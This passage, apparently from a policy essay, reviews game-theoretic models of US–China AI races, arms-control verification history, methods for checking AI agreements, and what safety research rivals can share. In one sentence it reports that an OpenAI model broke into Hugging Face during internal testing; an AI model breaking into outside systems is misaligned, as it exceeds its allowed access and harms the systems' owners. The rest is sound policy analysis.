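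For a constant hazard above α, the dividing line is

ω = *r*α / (λ − α + β)

where *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. In the paper's example, *r* is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If time runs in years, ω is 1/15, so firms always stop if the average delay is shorter than 15 years. The limit is so generous because a continuing race would end in disaster after one year on average, and a firm has little to lose by stopping. More impatient firms in less danger need faster news. With *r* at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the limit is 1.4 years.

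### When more transparency makes stopping harder

Fast news can't persuade a firm to stop if it is nearly sure that its rival never will. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that each firm may be "crazy", meaning that it races whatever happens. Among states, this might describe a government that doesn't believe in the danger or can't control its laboratories. Trust is then the probability that the rival is rational, and it falls into three zones:

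- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race until disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.
- With intermediate trust, two rational firms can stop together immediately, but they can also race forever. Neither will stop first on its own.
- With high trust, stopping first pays if the rival is otherwise likely to keep racing. Two rational firms might still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust rises.

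Faster detection moves the boundaries between these zones. The table uses the values from the paper's example, and its last column covers two firms that each think there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational.

| Average delay | Only racing is possible if trust is below | Stopping first pays if trust is above | Outcome at 8.3 percent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | They can stop together |
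| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | They race until disaster |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

Suppose two firms agree on a date to stop, but each learns whether the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is four years, a firm that wants to check on its rival before stopping must keep racing for a long time. This is so dangerous that the firm would rather stop on the agreed date. If the delay is two years, the risk of checking first is low enough to be tempting. Both firms would do it, so neither stops. If the delay is six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon, so stopping becomes possible again.

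With a six-month detection delay, the paper's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop is still 90 percent at 8.3 percent trust, but falls to 10 percent at 21 percent trust. Some trust is needed even with instant detection, because stopping first isn't worthwhile here if trust is below about 5 percent.

These levels of trust are low only because the danger in the example is so high. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1 and the delay is four years, the boundary of the low-trust zone rises from 7 to 34 percent.

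Governments that trust each other very little should therefore be wary of small improvements in monitoring, which could undermine an agreed date without making it safe to go first. But the result depends heavily on the rule that a firm can't restart. A state that could resume training after catching its rival cheating would risk less by keeping to the date.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after development stops, as it might if someone had already published a dangerous model's weights. Stopping then only keeps the danger from growing. Firms that already face a severe but steady danger have little future profit left to protect, so greater danger can prolong the race.

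### Keeping pace with safety work

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before it becomes dangerous, and this threshold rises at speed *g* as safety research and institutions improve. Both firms face a hazard λ, but only if at least one of them is above the threshold.

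Suppose the firms start level on the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace themselves, they advance at speed *g* and face no danger. If both race, they advance at speed 1. When both firms advance together, their profits grow at α − β for each unit of progress. Discounted at rate *r*, and measured in years of current profit, the two choices are worth

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

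racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, this threshold is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Racing makes profits grow 0.1 a year faster, so it is worthwhile for the two firms only if the hazard is below 0.1. With *r* at 0.3, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth 6.7 if the hazard is 0.05, 5 if it is 0.1, and 3.3 if it is 0.2.

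This calculation compares joint payoffs, so it shows which outcome the firms would choose together. It is not the full equilibrium condition, because a firm deciding alone must consider what its rival will do. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth at the full rate α, so racing can remain an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, that threshold is 0.25.

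If the hazard is below 0.1, joint racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not, because either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did. From 0.1 to 0.25, both are equilibria, so the firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. Above 0.25, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not. A firm slightly ahead would gain by slowing down temporarily, even against a rival that never slowed, because there is no danger until the rival catches up and crosses the threshold.

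In the middle range, the threat of a future race can keep both firms at a safe pace. Each firm holds back as long as the other does, and races permanently if the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.1. Joint racing would then no longer be stable at a hazard of 0.2.

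The firms can also slow down too late. If AI is already far above the threshold, they must wait for safety work to catch up, and the danger continues in the meantime. With *g* at 0.5, *r* at 0.3 and the hazard at 0.2, two evenly matched firms will wait if safety work needs less than about 1.6 years to catch up, but prefer to race if it needs longer.

### Hidden models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag *L* between the development of a model and its public release, to represent models that laboratories keep in-house at first. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but can't close the gap.

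Using the same values as before, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can survive:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | any lag |

Secrecy about internal models does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, because a delay of a few months can then decide whether an agreement holds. When the danger is greater, firms can agree to slow down despite long delays. But pacing is never guaranteed, since joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium however long the delay.

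The model unrealistically assumes that an AI system brings no benefit and poses no danger until its release. A laboratory can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which makes cheating more attractive. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the laboratory and report on its progress. In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. *Racing to Ruin* is less reassuring because the firms in its model doubt each other's rationality and can't restart after they stop. A state deciding whether to open its laboratories should therefore consider how much the two sides already trust each other and how easily each could resume development, as well as what evaluators might learn besides the pace of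 progress.

### From firms to states

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers model firms that maximise profits, and suggest only in footnotes that the results may apply to the United States and China. In the models, a firm hit by a disaster loses only its future profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that this kind of wider concern would make pacing easier. But a government may also value power over its rival, which profits don't capture.

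In the second model, fiercer rivalry widens the range of hazards in which both sides would be better off slowing down but can do so only if each expects the other to. If β rises from 0.3 to 0.4, each side loses more from the other's progress. A mutual race then brings both sides less, so joint pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 0.05 instead of 0.1. But unconditional racing is still stable up to a hazard of 0.25.

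The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker, but the United States has several competing frontier laboratories, and each could worry that the others will continue if it slows down. The US government would have to hold all of them to an agreement before China had much reason to trust it, and the Chinese government would have to do the same with its own developers.

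## Does checking an agreement reveal too much?

Inspectors who check an agreement may also learn things that it does not cover. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

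### The conditions for a deal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to give inspectors enough access to remove the fear of secret cheating because of the transparency–security trade-off. A deal must be transparent enough to deter cheating, but private enough that the inspecting state does not gain a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Many theories explain arms races by the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by allowing enough inspection.

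In their model, state B might secretly arm and state A watches for it. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

- δ is the value of a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret effort gives B the new weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Without inspections, A relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages.
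- *S* is the surplus from the deal, or what the two states together save by not arming or fighting.
- *k* is what one period of secret effort costs B.
- *W* is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon.
- *V* is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is what B risks by cheating, since A can reward B with up to *S* for keeping the deal and withdraw the reward if it learns that B cheated. A learns this if B's effort succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then learns of the new weapon, or if A detects a failed effort.

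Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, *k* is 0.2 and *W* − *V* is 10. The temptation is then −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75. If *S* is 6, the deal requires

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 6 ≥ 0.75

so A needs only about a 4 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If *S* is 1, it needs about 77 percent. Poor intelligence can therefore support a deal that saves both states a great deal, but not one that saves them little. Faster cheating also raises the requirement. With *S* at 6, doubling λ to 0.2 raises it from 4 to 12 percent.

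If outside intelligence is too weak, B can admit inspectors to raise τ. But inspections also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race. If what A could gain by exploiting the inspectors' findings, plus what B could gain by expelling them and arming, exceeds everything the two states have to share, no division will keep both in the deal. This limits how much B can safely reveal. If deterring cheating takes a 77 percent chance of detection, but inspections reveal too much once that chance exceeds 60 percent, the two states can't make a deal that would benefit both.

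If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in this model, however great the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that one period of cheating achieves little before A can respond. That assumption may not hold for AI if a short secret effort could produce a large advance. Coe and Vaynman also leave out false alarms, which would make a deal harder to sustain because a state could be punished even when it complied.

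### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm this from outside, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the Gulf War. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but Saddam also lived in them. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who hoped to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

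Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation, that Saddam kept up the doubt to deter Iran, and cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime. If this is right, Iraq was mainly protecting other secrets that the inspectors would have seen during their work.

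Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work, and the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspections. Air forces were harder to watch because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had shown that close supervision could work, but Britain would not accept it at home. Some of its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have given the French reason to doubt that promise.

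In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had privately decided that inspections of production facilities were not in the United States' interest either. By 1972, when SALT I was signed, satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors. The satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the agreement limited launchers instead of missiles.

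In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed small, mobile missiles that satellites could not follow. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In later talks, it proposed access to a single production site in each country. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty would ban, and the similar SS-25, which it would not. The Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted type. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

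Limits that a rival could check from outside succeeded more often because they gave the rival no new access. Its spies and satellites would have been watching anyway. The cases fit the theory well, but the trade-off was not the only obstacle. The freeze proposed in 1964, for example, would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

### Telling civilian from military use

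Missiles also became easier to recognise between 1964 and 1972. At first the Soviet space programme shared rockets and launch sites with the missile force. Later the missiles moved into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept to well-known launch centres. Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use such differences to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. They look at two properties:

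- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely.
- Integration is how widely the armed forces and ordinary industry use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Biotechnology is difficult on both counts. As Daley explains, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets.

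| Technology | Distinguishable? | Integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Little | Satellites could check the limits |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Naval treaties did without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel production | Hardly | Little | Many countries accepted intrusive inspections |
| Satellites since the 1970s | Hardly | Widely | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

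An AI data centre is easy to recognise because it holds thousands of advanced chips, uses a great deal of electricity and needs cooling equipment and fast networks. An agreement that only limited the size or number of data centres would therefore resemble a naval treaty. But the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and nobody can tell which from the outside. An agreement about what the chips compute would face the same problems as one on anti-satellite weapons. Daley notes that inspectors checking it might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training.

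### Ways to check an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed many ways to catch cheating while revealing less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, cautions that some of these methods are more mature than others and that any practical arrangement will need more research and testing.

Counting a state's chips can reveal how much computing power it has and where. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report, recommends tracking chips because secret data centres would be hard to find. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory, install cameras in data centres and compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tracking chips could work even if a developer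 spread its training over many small sites, which inspectors looking for large ones might miss.

A regulator can also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such a system as feasible when inspectors follow up its leads, but with significant shortcomings. The paper is about American export controls, but a treaty would be harder to enforce because a whole government might be cheating. The first count would also have to include smuggled chips, and nobody knows exactly how many of those have reached China. Even an honest count carries a military risk, because an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose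 targets.

Declarations of training runs would give states some warning of what their rivals are building. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each announce any run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. An inspector could check a declaration by comparing it with the electricity used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much extra work an operator could hide from an inspector who sees only the power readings and the numerical precision of the declared calculation. The energy needed for a calculation can vary, which leaves room for hidden work. The inspector can reduce the uncertainty by repeating the declared work on its own hardware, but it would probably need the developer's code and data, which are among the secrets the developer most wants to keep.

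Training computation is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, a developer can get a more dangerous model from a run below the threshold. It can also make an existing model more capable without a new training run by letting it reason for longer. Declarations therefore work best as warnings, and the parties would have to revise the threshold often.

Hardware attestation would let an inspector learn from a chip what software it is running. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software, which can identify the software by a code instead of containing it. Cloud companies already use attestation in confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company that runs the computer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports that confidential computing now works on AI chips, that Microsoft offers such a service,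 and that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on their own.

Rival governments would find attestation harder to trust than a cloud customer does. A state that owns the chips can take them apart to look for the key, and neither state may trust a processor that the other designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a separate gateway, still only a schematic design, that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster for inspectors to check later. Attestation is already in commercial use, but its use between hostile states is at an early stage.

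Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that it had followed an agreed training procedure without showing its code, data or weights. But some statements about AI are hard to prove by calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a drug designed by AI, which a laboratory has to test before anyone knows whether it works. Researchers have found limits on how quickly anyone can verify such claims, even when the data need not stay private. Proving that a model can't help people build weapons may be similarly hard, because someone has to judge whether its answers would work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes evaluating frontier models' abilities as an unsolved problem.

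Proofs and attestations cover only the work a state submits for checking. A perfect proof about one data centre doesn't rule out another, so cryptography can't replace an accurate count of the chips. Employees may know about a hidden site that inspectors have missed, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among the main methods of verification.

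### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley argues that AI improves both monitoring and spying. An analyst with a strong AI system can find a forbidden training run in data that would once have revealed little, but can also find secrets in the same data. A series of reports that each reveal almost nothing may together show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and chip purchases, they may show when its next model is due. The inspected state must also consider what its rival could learn from this data in five years with better AI.

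He therefore asks for "filterability". Inspectors must be able to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, and the inspected state must be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The idea builds on Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. The host can choose where a camera points and how sharp its pictures are. It can confiscate an inspector's notes, but it can't erase what the inspector remembers. Vaynman expected AI monitoring to make agreements less likely, because states would keep their algorithms secret and the inspected side could not tell what information the algorithms extracted. MIRI is more hopeful, and suggests that an AI system could classify what a data centre is doing without passing on sensitive details.

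The missile sensor in the INF talks was a simple filter of this kind. A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying would be another, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why a government might doubt the inspector's neutrality.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University gives the most optimistic technical reply. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed design. The inspecting state receives a signed hash of each output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the output. The operator can also calculate the hash to confirm that the message contains nothing else. The operator keeps the inputs on site for an agreed time, and the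 inspecting state chooses which outputs to audit.

Random audits can be very effective. Suppose they cover 1 percent of the outputs and expose every false record they check. An operator that falsifies 300 outputs then has about a 95 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), which would satisfy even the 77 percent requirement in the earlier example. The audits would not catch forbidden work done on undeclared chips.

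These designs could address a state's fear of losing its model weights and data. They do less to hide the timing and scale of its AI work, which a rival can infer from compliance records. How much this matters depends on the kind of race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, knowing each other's progress can make rivals safer unless small leads are decisive. Daley knows of work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that a complete system could withstand a hostile state.

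He also describes a cycle that better technology may not break. A state that fears spying restricts access, so its rival is less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents of a nuclear test ban, for example, stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and the two sides made different assumptions. An AI agreement would invite similar disputes about how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how soon. Detection speed matters in models of a race, and in practice an inspector who finds a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model is too late to stop it.

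Daley proposes testing the methods jointly before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this with methods for detecting nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Daley's rounds would be much shorter. In them, government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would find out what each method detects, what information it reveals and how quickly it gives warning. Governments would also have to decide what they want to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by people who are building such tools, asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim.

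## What can a leading state share about safety without losing its lead?

Daley proposes joint tests of verification methods, which would require a leading state to share some knowledge with its rival. The leader may have reason to share more than that, because an accident in the rival's laboratory could harm both countries. If American researchers found a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself onto other computers, the United States would be safer if Chinese laboratories used it too. But if the method also made models more useful, sharing it would narrow the United States' lead.

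### Can safety be separated from capability?

Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, so sharing them could help a rival. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Developers use RLHF to discourage harmful answers, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites it as also improving performance. Safety testers, too, must draw out a model's best performance to learn the worst it could do, and their methods are useful to any developer. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models.

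Even a technique that teaches a rival nothing about capability can free some of its resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^α / *p*^θ

Here *X* is the computing power it uses for safety, *p* is its system's performance, and *A* measures how productively it uses that computing power. The exponent α measures how quickly safety improves as *X* rises, and θ measures how much harder safety is to achieve as *p* rises.

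Suppose a rival's odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and the leader gives it a technique that doubles *A*. If the rival changes nothing else, its odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. But if α is 0.5 and θ is 0, it could keep its old odds with a quarter of the computing power it had used for safety and move the rest to performance. If it had used 10 percent for safety, it would then have 97.5 percent for performance instead of 90. If performance grows with the square root of computing power, the rival's performance would rise by about 4 percent, which would slightly narrow the leader's lead without making disaster less likely.

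A high θ means a high "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe. Jensen and colleagues find that when this tax is high, subsidies that narrow the gap between two developers encourage both to cut corners. A leader therefore has a safety reason, as well as a selfish one, to share its safety techniques but not what made its models powerful.

### Which research is safest to share

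*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers four risks of working with a rival:

- The work could make the most capable AI systems more capable still.
- It could help the rival more than the leader.
- It could expose other national secrets. A study of how AI might attack a country's power grid, for instance, requires detailed knowledge of the grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

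The researchers then apply these risks to four areas of safety work.

| Area | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance later | Less risky |
| Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | Governments may push for wording that favours their own industry | Less risky |
| Infrastructure, such as software and computing power for safety research | A partner could use it to build more capable systems, or tamper with it | More risky |
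| Evaluations, or tests of what models can do | Tests for dangerous abilities can reveal secrets and ways to improve performance | More risky |

Verification methods are relatively safe to share because they mostly confirm claims that a developer has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not improve the next run. Partners can also publish the code and pay outsiders to look for mistakes, which makes flaws harder to hide. Protocols reveal little because they mostly contain what both sides already know.

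Within each area of the ranking, some work is much more sensitive than the rest. Two rivals could test models together for false or biased answers without revealing much, but testing them for hacking ability is far more sensitive. They could also share the software that runs the tests while keeping the most sensitive tests to themselves.

These are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements. They did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, and a leader might learn more about its rival's dangerous models from a risky joint test than from a safe joint protocol. The favourable judgment on verification applies mainly to developing the methods. Inspections still involve the transparency–security trade-off.

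### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war that neither government wanted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* draws on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

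Later cases went less well. In the 1990s China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the United States refused. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear arsenal but withheld its lock technology. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. An AI laboratory might similarly suspect safety software from a foreign rival.

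RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the locks that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. The United States and China once had such contacts. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker recalls that the two countries pursued scientific cooperation after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended it to civil nuclear safety. China was a latecomer and eager to learn. About ten years ago, the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear-risk nonprofit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July.

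The history suggests that the safety ideas easiest for a leading state to share are those it can explain in a few pages. A technique that works only after months of joint engineering on a frontier model is harder to share, because teaching it properly means showing how the model works. RAND suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects with China and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead.

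### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer a laggard other discoveries in return for giving up research on a powerful technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

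In one model, two states make discoveries at random. Every discovery brings some benefit, and one will be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. The states can strike a bargain in which only the leader does research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

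The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning. In the paper's main example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery that goes beyond what the leader already knows has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The second column of the table shows how often the laggard would win an open race under these rules.

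| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Will the leader share? | Will the laggard stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No | Yes |

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares its discoveries in return for the laggard leaving the race, but this deal holds only when the gap between them is two discoveries. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to keep racing, and a leader that is three ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. By contrast, in the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, a large known gap makes a race safer.

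A larger prize, meaning a larger difference between winning and losing the race, can make the deal easier to reach. In the example, each discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and the states split this if both have it, so sharing one reduces the leader's payoff by 0.45 a period. Winning the race is worth 1 a period and losing it is worth −4, a difference of 5. If losing is worth −1 instead, the difference falls to 2. The laggard would then stay out whatever the gap between the two states, but the leader would refuse to share whatever the gap, because it has less to fear from an open race.

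Whether the states make a deal also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a lagging state that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they are worth too much, the two sides won't both agree to a deal, whatever the gap between them.

A leading state can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge when offering money would fail. If the leader pays money, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. In other cases, though, only money works.

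The deal can sometimes survive without monitoring. A laggard that researches in secret must fund the work and risks an accident that would expose it, so cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is probably far off. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead hand over one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final version promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

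The evidence that this bargain prevented the spread of weapons is mixed. Some research finds that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Dane Swango, who has studied the negotiations, argues that the treaty was not a trade, because the United States was not committed to helping every member and did help some states outside it.

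An AI version would be harder to arrange. Reactors and bombs are different objects, though the knowledge behind them overlaps, whereas a better way of training an ordinary model may also help with the most powerful one. Nobody knows how many discoveries separate two states that are a few months apart, so governments could not easily tell whether the gap was the right size for a deal. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, which would at least be simple to define. They leave open whether a total ban would be better for the most dangerous technologies.

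### What common standards add

Under a common standard, each state does its own safety work but must meet the same minimum. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, with a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9, two evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 0.37, which gives each a payoff of 0.20 and leaves a 63 percent risk of disaster. If a standard holds both to 0.8, neither falls behind, the risk drops to 20 percent, and each payoff rises to 0.44.

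But if one state secretly lowers its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent and its payoff rises to 0.48, while the state that keeps its word gets 0.33. When neither can see the other's safety level, both have a reason to cheat, and the standard no longer removes the fear that a less careful rival will get ahead.

Shared standards can help governments understand each other's safety information even when they don't yet trust each other. If American and Chinese developers run the same test in the same way, each government can interpret the other's results. A shared definition of an AI incident would also make accident reports easier to interpret. States can also agree on how developers should protect model weights without revealing their own security systems, as they already do with international standards for cryptographic equipment.

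AI developers already committed to publishing safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit, and several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments released by a think tank under a Chinese ministry. Outsiders can see whether a company publishes a framework, but it is much harder for them to see whether the company follows it with a model used only in-house.

Governments can also use standards to gain a commercial advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes how Chinese organisations pushed favourable telecommunications standards through an international body. They then used world trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. According to the paper, such misuse is an exception, and the most influential standards bodies still work well.

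RAND considers incident reporting one of the safer subjects to discuss with China, but compliance is hard to check because a laboratory that hides a dangerous discovery looks the same as one that has found nothing.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

A laboratory may hide its discovery of a dangerous AI capability because a warning would reveal its progress to rivals. Haotian Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, models a laboratory that has firm evidence of such a capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. Although the warning contains no technical instructions or test scores, rivals may conclude that they are falling behind, because advanced laboratories find such dangers more often than others.

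In Ding's example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced. The rival gains 10 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Once the danger is certain, speeding up also loses the rival 6 in either case, so the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced.

A warning is worth 4 to the laboratory, but preparing one reduces its payoff by anything from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely. If the rival speeds up, the laboratory loses 1, or 3 if it is advanced and so has a valuable lead to protect.

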